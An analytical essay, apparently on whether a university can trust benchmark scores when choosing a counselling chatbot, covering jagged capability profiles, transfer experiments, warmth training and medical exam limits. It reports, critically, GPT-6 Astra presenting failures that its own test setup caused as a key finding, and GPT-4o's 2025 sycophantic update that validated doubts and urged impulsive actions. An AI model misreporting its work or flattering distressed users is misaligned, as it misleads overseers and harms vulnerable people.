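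The frontier is the boundary between what a model can and can't do. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally difficult to a person may lie on opposite sides of it. The 19-point loss was due to the consultants as well as GPT-4, because they could have ignored its output but apparently couldn't tell that they should. The researchers chose that task because GPT-4 was bad at it, so we can't infer from the experiment how common such tasks are.

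The experiment is also dated, because GPT-4 came out in early 2023 and the best models have since become far more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, one of the experiment's authors, now describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. So Mollick thinks performance is still uneven despite this rise in general capability.

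### Measuring unevenness against people

Raw scores can't establish that a profile is jagged, because 40% may be a poor result on one test and an excellent one on another. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with people. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ)/σ

They limit z to the range from −3 to 3, so that one superhuman result can't dominate the profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across N tasks:

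J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

In the worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so z = 1.99. It scored 41% on a set of visual puzzles where people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, so z = −1.02. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, or 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its J was 0.91. The new model was better at both tasks and also less jagged, because it had improved more at the puzzles.

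A model can have a low J and still be bad at every task. Suppose that professionals' scores in the invented table have a standard deviation of 10 on every task. Model A is then at least four standard deviations below them on every task. The limit sets all four of its z-scores to −3, so its J is 0, a perfectly smooth profile. Model D's J is 1.97. Someone choosing a counsellor needs the full profile, especially the z-score for the task at hand.

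The result also depends on which tasks go into the profile and whom the model is compared with. Morris and colleagues say the tasks can be chosen by mental abilities such as memory, by practical skills such as coding or social and emotional skills, or by what people actually use models for. They warn that nobody has shown that the mental abilities predict how well a model does practical work. Their worked example also mixes two comparison groups, because they treat the human average in the mathematics competition as an expert average.

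People have uneven skills too, so a model counts as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. Her examples concern how a single model does on problems that a person would consider alike. The claim would be wrong if applied to comparisons between models, because Ilić and Gignac found that test scores correlate more strongly across models than across people.

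One maths problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Researchers at Apple added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The answer is still 190, but every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this one. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's may well not make this mistake. The example still shows why people misjudge models. They expect a child who solves the first version to solve the second, which is usually right, and they may expect the same of a model.

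### Leading models at the work of a research organisation

Epoch AI, which produces the general index described in the previous section, has also tested whether leading models can do its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

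Epoch AI's staff then graded the results with the rubrics they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart too cluttered to communicate much.

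A score of 65% was still a failure on each task, because an employee who submitted such work would have had to redo or revise it. Similarly, a counselling reply can be warm, clear and accurate and meet nine out of ten rubric criteria, but a service would reject it if the one it missed was asking about immediate danger.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round of tests, run in November on six models, including the successors to both leaders. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's general index, but on Epoch AI's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. No model met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and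 miss the most important findings.

Some of the 17-point gap may be due to chance. If this round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average difference would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The gap would then probably reflect a real difference, but the real difference could be 5 points or 30. Epoch AI is also one small employer, and another employer's tasks might have favoured the other model. Even so, someone who had only the index would have expected no difference. The tasks were also office work, which resembles the index's benchmarks much more than a conversation with a frightened student does.

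### Why profiles are uneven

One proposed cause of uneven performance is training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct results more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, because a program can compare answers or run tests. No program can check whether a reply helped a student in distress. Developers can use people's preferences or an automated judge instead, but those may reward flattery. Morris and colleagues suggest that training with checkable rewards may make performance more uneven by pushing models towards specific goals. They present this as something for developers to measure, and testing it properly would take controlled training experiments.

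In Epoch AI's first round, the models were better at tasks with clear criteria, which fits this explanation. This is weak evidence, though, because open-ended tasks also tend to have more parts, need more context and give graders more to object to. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly reports, tentatively, that open-ended research is still hard for models working as agents. It predicts that progress on checkable tasks will bring faster gains in narrow areas, such as efficiency, rather than in all areas.

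Whether answers can be checked doesn't explain every difference in performance. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on their test of eleven specialised fields but did badly at software engineering. Programs can check answers in both mathematics and software, so the difference more likely comes from what each developer worked on. This fits the "contingent" reading of the general factor, in which separate abilities rise together because developers pay to improve all of them.

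Mitchell points to a more basic difference, which is that people learn by acting on the world, with bodies, drives and a concern for the consequences, while a language model learns mainly by predicting text. If this is the cause, models should be weakest at tasks where text is a poor substitute for experience, which might include counselling. It is harder to see how this difference would explain why models are misled by an irrelevant detail in an arithmetic problem, such as the size of five kiwis. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", but this describes the problem without explaining it.

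Part of the unevenness may come from the tests. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for the benchmark. Such training produces high scores that don't carry over to similar work. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made tests and training data, has extended GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks. The top five models on its leaderboard score 13 to 27 points lower on the extended version than on the public one. Fable 5 has the lowest public score of the five, at 78.6%, and the highest score on Mercor's version, at 65.3%. The rank correlation between the two versions is −0.2. Mercor's tasks may be harder, which would lower the scores but not necessarily change the order. Five models from the top of a leaderboard are too few to support a firm conclusion.

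### Whether weak spots last

Measured weaknesses have often disappeared quickly. Gemini's score on the visual puzzles rose from 41% to 75% in one generation, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later and harder test in the same series. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty in six months. Epoch AI dropped a chart-making task from its own evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

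Rapid progress in a game fits the explanation from checkable rewards, because a game has a clear winner. Progress on the Remote Labor Index is harder to explain this way, because human judges decide whether a model's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index was first published and that Fable 5 now succeeds on 15.8%, a sixfold increase that still leaves most projects failing. OpenAI's work on ChatGPT's replies to prompts about psychosis and suicide is closer to counselling, and scores there also rose sharply once the company had defined what it wanted and measured it.

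When models improve on a measured weakness, they may also improve a little on similar tasks that weren't measured. Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, so models have learned a lot about it from text. Its sequel came out in 2026, so GPT-6 Astra could not have relied on years of written advice about it. The model won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% at the original's, although the sequel's hardest setting is easier and top players win about 95% of games there.

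Models don't yet appear to correct their own weaknesses through practice. Epoch AI's *Our latest benchmark suggests AI struggles to learn from experience* describes a test in which models played a complex board game repeatedly, with little sign that they learned from their mistakes. A trainee counsellor who misreads a student in the first week can do better in the second, but a model with the same fault will probably keep it until its developer finds out. That may take a long time if those students stop writing to it.

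Morris and colleagues expect performance to remain uneven across tasks, but accept that this may be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced system might remove its own weaknesses. Because models are improving quickly, a university choosing one this term has reason to test the current version and repeat the test after each update, rather than assume that progress has already removed weaknesses nobody has looked for.

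### What people expect after seeing one answer

An uneven model would do less harm if people could tell which tasks it was bad at. Few users consult benchmarks. Most try a model on a few tasks and infer from the results what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people make this inference the "human generalization function", and they ran a large survey to measure it.

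Each respondent first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey did not name any model. Its 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from law and medicine to logic puzzles. Respondents did not revise their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would lead to revisions, and used more of those pairs. They collected 18,972 responses.

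People's generalisations were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified the pair that did about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour did little to change expectations about a hard chemistry question, whereas a wrong answer lowered them. Lowering expectations in this way is sensible with people, because someone who fails at easy things will rarely manage hard ones, but it may be a mistake with a model whose abilities are uneven.

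People also made the opposite mistake. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy. People who saw this answer became more confident that the model could judge two short scenarios, including one where the narrator sticks a knife in someone's heart, but it got that question wrong. The question's format is awkward, as the earlier results on moral scenarios suggested, but the respondents saw the format too and still expected the model to answer correctly.

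Such mistakes can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The same user, impressed by the second model, gives it all three kinds of question, and if they are equally common, it gets a third of them wrong. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen with almost any pair of models in which one can do everything the other can and more, if people choose the wrong questions. The proof doesn't establish how often people do this.

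To estimate that, they compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. Let y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it does not, and let b be the probability that people give to a correct answer. If trusting a wrong answer costs α times as much as passing up a right one, the score is

average of [y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] ÷ average of [y + α(1 − y)].

Someone who weighs errors this way should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). The threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. Higher scores mean expectations matched the model's performance better.

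| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models when the penalty for errors was low and last when it was highest. Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, ranked first at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence and so do worse when the penalty for errors is high.

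The data support a weaker conclusion, because GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only 0.013 at the 99% threshold. The comparison used 500 random pairs of questions and BERT's predictions of what people would expect, so a difference this small could well be due to chance. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt (1 − b) about the questions a model got wrong, and dividing by the second average removes nearly all the credit for getting fewer questions wrong. The scores therefore imply that people were, on average, a little over 60% confident in the answers that either model got wrong. GPT-4's errors were about as hard to foresee as Alpaca's, but it made fewer of them, so it could still have been the safer model to use.

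This is a concern for the chat service because a better model makes fewer mistakes, but students may not be any better at predicting the ones that remain. However, real users see many answers from a model rather than one, and they may have learned more about its limits since 2024. Morris and colleagues propose comparing a model's measured profile with the profile its users perceive, and telling users about the weak spots. They concede that this information might confuse people.

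## Training experiments on what carries over between domains

Models that do well at coding tend to do well on medical exams, but this correlation doesn't show whether making a model better at coding would also make it better at medicine. The scores could rise together because one ability serves both (the deep reading of the general factor) or because developers pay to improve both (the contingent reading). Researchers can investigate this by training a model in one domain and testing it in another.

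Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In reinforcement learning, it learns from scores on its own replies. The scores may come from a program that checks answers or from a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people would prefer.

A clean transfer experiment compares two copies of the same base model that differ in one piece of training. Suppose one copy is trained on coding and then detects more veiled mentions of suicide than the other. The copies have the same size and earlier training, so the coding training must have caused the improvement. Ideally, the comparison copy should get an equal amount of neutral training, because almost any training changes a model in unintended ways.

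In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) drew conclusions about transfer, but they trained no models, so their data can't show whether learning in one domain improves performance in another. They gave six models 1,000 questions from the US bar exam and 240 problems in logic and probability, then calculated a correlation between legal and reasoning scores for each model. The correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.29, and they concluded that progress in a specialised domain does not contribute to general reasoning. But their p-values imply that each correlation rests on seven pairs of scores, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Across the six models, average legal and reasoning scores correlate at 0.83. With only six models, that estimate is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.98), but it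 suggests that models with higher legal scores also tend to have higher reasoning scores.

### From mathematics to conversation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, only on mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, limited to those with correct answers. Another was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer.

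| Average score | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Medical questions alone | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The last row includes following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Imitation cut that score by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised it. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern among more than 20 published models, and they think this is because reinforcement learning changes a model less. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "But" and "So". Imitation also changed how readily it used many words unrelated to the task.

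The transfer to other reasoning is less impressive than it looks. About two thirds of the gain comes from a single planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. A base model may score so low partly because it hasn't learned to answer in the expected form. Without that test, the average rises from 36.6 to 46.2. The same problem distorts the summary measure in the study, the Transferability Index:

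index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) ÷ (average relative gain in mathematics).

A third copy, trained to imitate solutions written without lengthy reasoning, barely improved at mathematics (from 27.7 to 32.3), but its index for other reasoning is 741.5, against 79.6 for the reinforcement-learning copy. The medical score, which is easier to interpret than the index, rose by only 2.6 points while the mathematics score nearly doubled. The small medical gain is unsurprising because mathematics problems don't teach medicine.

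Unlike these tests, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also examined whether people would like the model's replies. It varied the practice material and the scoring separately, and each copy of a smaller Qwen model practised on 5,000 prompts. For two benchmarks, the conversation columns below give the percentage of open-ended requests on which an automated judge preferred the copy's reply to a reference model's.

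| Training | Mathematics | Code | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, scored by an answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Open-ended requests, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training made the model much better at conversation, and conversation training made it as good at mathematics as mathematics training did. Both results fit the idea of a shared ability. But mathematics training improved conversation less than conversation training did, and more of it probably wouldn't have closed the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two conversation benchmarks, nearly the same as the copy trained on 5,000 mathematics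 problems.

Yin and colleagues checked whether the mathematics gains were real and found that reasoning errors had fallen from 26.6% to about 20%, while badly formatted answers had been rare from the start. Part of the improvement in conversation may still come from a base model learning to give a proper answer at all. If so, a model already trained to converse, like every model the university is considering, would gain less.

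Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports that small models trained to pick the best of several mathematics solutions also became better at picking programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. One suggested reason is that faulty programs can pass the tests used to score them.

Better reasoning therefore improves conversation somewhat, as the university's inference requires, but training on conversation improves it much more. However, these conversations were ordinary requests, and the scores measure what a judge prefers, which in counselling may be the wrong reply.

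### Warmth, accuracy and flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else changes when a model is trained to be warmer, as a counselling service might want. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and used GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies and tested them on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

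The warm copies made more errors than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on medical questions. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, because the warm copies were more likely to agree with it. The warm copies did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points in general knowledge. A university that compared the other four pairs on those tests would not have detected the increase in errors.

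To test whether fine-tuning itself, rather than warmth, had raised the error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below, which suggests that warmth caused the increase.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree with the earlier study in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They used three models with about 8 billion parameters and 15,870 conversations from the same source. They also added a control that the earlier study lacked, training copies of the models on the original replies with no change of tone. These neutral copies deteriorated about as much as the warm ones. In the worst case, a small DeepSeek model's score on school mathematics fell from 82% to 55% after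 neutral training and 59% after warm training, while its score on medical exam questions fell from 68% to 58% after neutral training and 59% after warm training. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between rambling training conversations and single-question tests. When they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, most of the losses disappeared, even with warm replies.

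Both studies may be right about the models they used, because small models seem to lose more from any fine-tuning. The cold copies that held up well came from models with at least 32 billion parameters or from GPT-4o.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that training for warmth can do harm. In their second experiment, they trained some copies to use a warm tone everywhere and others to use a tone suited to the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether a model stays honest about its beliefs when a prompt pressures it, the uniformly warm copy did worst for all three models. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27% with uniform warmth and to 42% with the varied tone. Their sycophancy test could hardly have detected harm in Llama, because Llama resisted the user's view in only 3.7% of cases before they trained it.

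After warm training on the ChatGPT conversations, GPT-4o's ratings of the DeepSeek model's replies to mental health questions rose from 3.55 to 4.49, but the model's medical exam score fell by 9 points. The university would have missed this drop if it had relied only on the automated ratings.

OpenAI ran into a related problem with a live product in April 2025, when it updated GPT‑4o to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective" (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update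 after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that training had given too much weight to users' "thumbs up" ratings.

There was no control copy, so the explanation relies on OpenAI's own diagnosis, which is plausible. A student who believes that all her friends despise her may well give a thumbs up to a reply that takes her side, and training on such ratings would teach the model to take her side more often.

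### Practice with simulated patients

Developers can also reward several qualities at once, so that a model isn't rewarded for being warm but wrong. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) tried this with a psychiatrist's first interview with a new patient. They started from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model, and generated 48,243 fictional patients. Another model played each patient and revealed important facts only if the interviewer built some trust and asked the right questions. A larger model graded the whole interview on diagnosis, treatment, communication and record-keeping, and subtracted points for safety failures. These grades were the reward for reinforcement learning.

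To test the trained model, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, running each scenario with both the trained model and the base model. Both models had the same detailed instructions on how to conduct the interview. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them, and scored the trained model higher in 46 of the 60 pairs.

| Measure | Base model | Trained model |
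|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, average of four ratings | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Clinical skills, out of 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Communication checklist, scored by the "patients" | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| Interviews with an appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Interviews with comprehensive and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |

The median interview lasted 8 turns with the base model and 60 with the trained model. The largest gains were in history-taking, such as asking about past illnesses and physical symptoms. The evidence that training improved the relationship with "patients" is weaker. The "patients" rated the trained model as more empathic, but the graders found no clear difference in how well it fostered the relationship, and the difference on a general satisfaction questionnaire could have been due to chance.

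A clinical-skills score of 3.04 is only just above "satisfactory". In a separate test with 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the trained model failed to escalate urgent cases in 12.9% of scenarios, compared with 30.5% for the base model. It often missed these cases because the patient had hidden a crisis behind an ordinary complaint. An ordinary filter on the model's output would not catch such a failure, because the model's mistake was leaving out a question it should have asked.

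Simulation scores exaggerated the improvement. Measured in standard deviations of the difference between paired interviews, the gain was 2.11 with simulated patients and an automated judge, but 0.71 when psychiatrists played the patients and judged the interviews. Across scenarios, the gains in the automated scores were almost uncorrelated with the gains in the psychiatrists' scores (a correlation of 0.09). Still, skills learned with simulated patients carried over to interviews with people playing patients.

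*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A small Qwen model practised ten-turn sessions with simulated patients, and an automated judge scored nine skills from a scale that supervisors use for human therapists. Two CBT-trained practitioners then rated 20 dialogues from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means "satisfactory", the average skill rating rose from 0.15 to 0.57. The average rate of four kinds of safety failure fell from 38% to 20%, and failures to address a crisis fell from about half the dialogues to a fifth.

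The reward in TherapyGym included a penalty for unsafe replies. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the average failure rate, as scored by an automated judge, was 43%, compared with 13% with the penalty and 38% before any training. Training on therapy techniques alone hadn't made the model safer. If skill at CBT doesn't help a model notice a crisis, the university has little reason to expect that skill at coding will.

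### Added knowledge and changed conduct

These gains seem to conflict with evidence that medical training adds little to a general model. Kim and Yoon found that medically trained models did not substantially outperform general ones of similar size. Shi and colleagues' 4,803 training examples also included medical questions, yet scores on medical exam questions changed by between −4 and +2 points.

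Neither result settles how much medical fine-tuning helps. Kim and Yoon compared finished models, which differ in many ways besides their medical training. Shi and colleagues were studying tone, used a small set of examples, and did not train a copy of their model without the medical examples for comparison. Medical training could matter more in a speciality with little published text, or for a model too small to have learned much medicine beforehand.

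Further training on medical text may add little, because a general model has already read an enormous amount of medicine. Training it to use that knowledge in conversation could help more. Suppose a model knows which question to ask in 95% of interviews but asks it in only 40% of those. It then asks the right question in 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of interviews. If medical texts raise its knowledge to 97%, this figure rises to 38.8%. If training instead gets it to ask in 80% of the interviews where it knows the question, the figure rises to 76%.

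The psychiatric experiment fits this account. Schmidgall and colleagues added no medical texts, and their model improved most at gathering information. Treatment planning, which they think depends more on knowledge, improved less. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment fits it too. Their warm copies kept their scores on knowledge tests but more often gave the wrong answer when a user was sad or mistaken.

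Training a model's conduct can also teach it some knowledge, because it can learn from its grades which questions matter. The larger model that wrote the fictional patients and graded the interviews may have passed on some of its medical knowledge this way.

The base model's interviews were short even though it had been told to take a structured history and screen for danger. Careful instructions may therefore not be enough to get competent counselling from a model, at least a lightweight one. Schmidgall and colleagues didn't test whether a frontier model would have interviewed better without special training.

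In TherapyGym, the automated judge scored the small model's CBT skill at 0.16 before training and 0.59 after thousands of simulated sessions. Two larger general models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, did about as well without this training, scoring 0.65 and 0.61 when given only a prompt. This is some evidence for the university's inference about technique, but the comparison doesn't cover how the larger models handled a crisis.

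## Medical exams compared with clinical work graded by experts

The experiment on psychiatric interviews suggests that a model can know medicine and still conduct a poor interview, so a test of knowledge may be a poor guide to clinical work. Many evaluations test little besides knowledge. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical medicine, published between January 2022 and September 2025. Exam-style tasks were used in 1,704 studies and simulated scenarios in 1,857. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

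### What an exam question supplies

One question from a set based on the US licensing exam describes a 46-year-old woman who sees double and has eye pain when she reads the newspaper. Her periods stopped three months ago, and she has been sweating and losing weight. She has a fast pulse, an enlarged thyroid gland and bulging eyes. The candidate must pick the cause of her eye trouble from four options. The correct answer is a build-up of a sugary substance behind the eyes, a complication of thyroid disease.

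*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts exam questions with those that patients ask, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" A patient with the thyroid disease might write only that she sees double when she reads. A doctor would have to ask about her weight and her periods, which she has no reason to connect with her eyes. The exam writer has already collected those facts, left out most of the irrelevant ones, and made sure that the options include a single best answer. In a clinic, the right response may be to wait a week, order a test or admit that the cause is unclear.

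### What happens when researchers alter the questions

If a model can recognise the right option but not produce it, hiding the options should lower its score. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical exam questions, with and without the options. Hiding the options lowered the average score from 82.3% to 50.9%, and individual models lost between about 24 and 40 points. Models trained on medical data seemed to rely on the options more than general models did.

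Lucky guesses explain little of the fall. Suppose every question has four options and a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it knows a share k of the answers, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 82.3% means k is 76.4%. Hiding the options would lower the score by 6 points, not 31. Partial knowledge probably explains more, because a model that can rule out two options has a much easier choice. Doctors also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it.

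Marking may explain some of the rest, because someone has to decide whether a freely worded answer matches the official one. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, had one question that every model got wrong at first. When a list of answers to choose from was added, 27 of 28 models got it right. Either the models had known the answer but worded it differently, or the list made the question easier.

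*AusClinBench* also separates missing knowledge from bad reasoning by asking each question twice, once from memory and once with the relevant policy clause provided. In 20.1% of cases, a model was wrong from memory but right with the clause, and in only 2.4% was it wrong both times. These models could mostly apply a rule once they had it, but despite their general capability they didn't know every local rule, and a clinic would need to supply the missing ones.

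Another way to alter a question is to replace the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that has memorised the original answer can no longer find it and has to reject every other option. *None of the Others* (2025) did this to general rather than medical exams, and scores fell by between 10% and 92.5% of their original value. At the largest drop, a model that originally scored 80% would score 6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The drops could be a sign of memorisation, but the models may also have learned that "none of the others" is rarely the right answer in real exams. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found large drops on medical questions when several statements were correct or none was.

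Altered questions therefore show that exam scores overstate what a model can produce unaided, but a drop of 31 points doesn't mean that 31 points of the original score came from pattern-matching. Unaltered exams no longer distinguish between the leading models. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, ran eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on three tests of medical knowledge. It excluded all three tests because the scores had clustered near the top.

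### What a score of 44.8 on BRIDGE averages

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on text from real care instead of exam questions. It has 87 tasks in nine languages, of which 68 come from health records and case reports and 19 from online consultations between patients and doctors. Of the 95 models tested, the best scored 44.8 out of 100 when given no worked examples.

Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* contrasts this BRIDGE score with a score of 92 on medical exams and attributes both to the same model. In the paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.8 on BRIDGE, but the exam score of 92 is DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2 on BRIDGE, so the contrast is almost the same. However, the two scores measure success differently, since the exam score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, while the BRIDGE score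 averages several measures across very different tasks.

| Type of task | Best score without examples | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 | Accuracy |
| Classifying a text, for example by diagnosis | 70.9 | Accuracy |
| Finding and labelling medical terms | 49.4 | F1 |
| Judging how similar two texts are | 48.5 | Accuracy |
| Summarising | 34.7 | ROUGE |
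| Extracting events with details such as severity | 31.8 | F1 |
| Answering questions | 18.4 | ROUGE |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 | Accuracy or F1 |

F1 combines the share of a model's extracted items that match the official labels with the share of official labels that the model found. A model that finds the right symptom but labels it "moderate" when the official label is "severe" gets no credit for that item.

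ROUGE measures how much of the wording two texts share. BRIDGE averages three versions of it, which count shared words, shared pairs of neighbouring words and the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Suppose the official answer is "Stop ibuprofen and drink more water". The reply "Avoid taking ibuprofen, keep well hydrated" gives the same advice but shares only the word "ibuprofen", so it scores 17, 0 and 17, for an average of 11. The reply "Stop water and drink more ibuprofen" is dangerous, but it scores 100, 40 and 67, for an average of 69. A score of 18.4 for answering questions could therefore come from good answers or bad ones.

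Giving the models five randomly chosen worked examples of each task also raised scores substantially. Of the 95 models, 91 improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score on the benchmark. Five examples show a model which labels and format the task requires, but they can't teach it much medicine.

So part of the gap between 92 and 44.8 comes from scoring rules. The size of that part is unknown because no clinicians took the test for comparison. Some of the weakness is real, though. Every model did worse on one of the Russian tasks than on the English task it was fully translated from, with the same scoring. Accuracy at medical coding stayed around 15% even with examples, although human coders can look codes up and these models could not.

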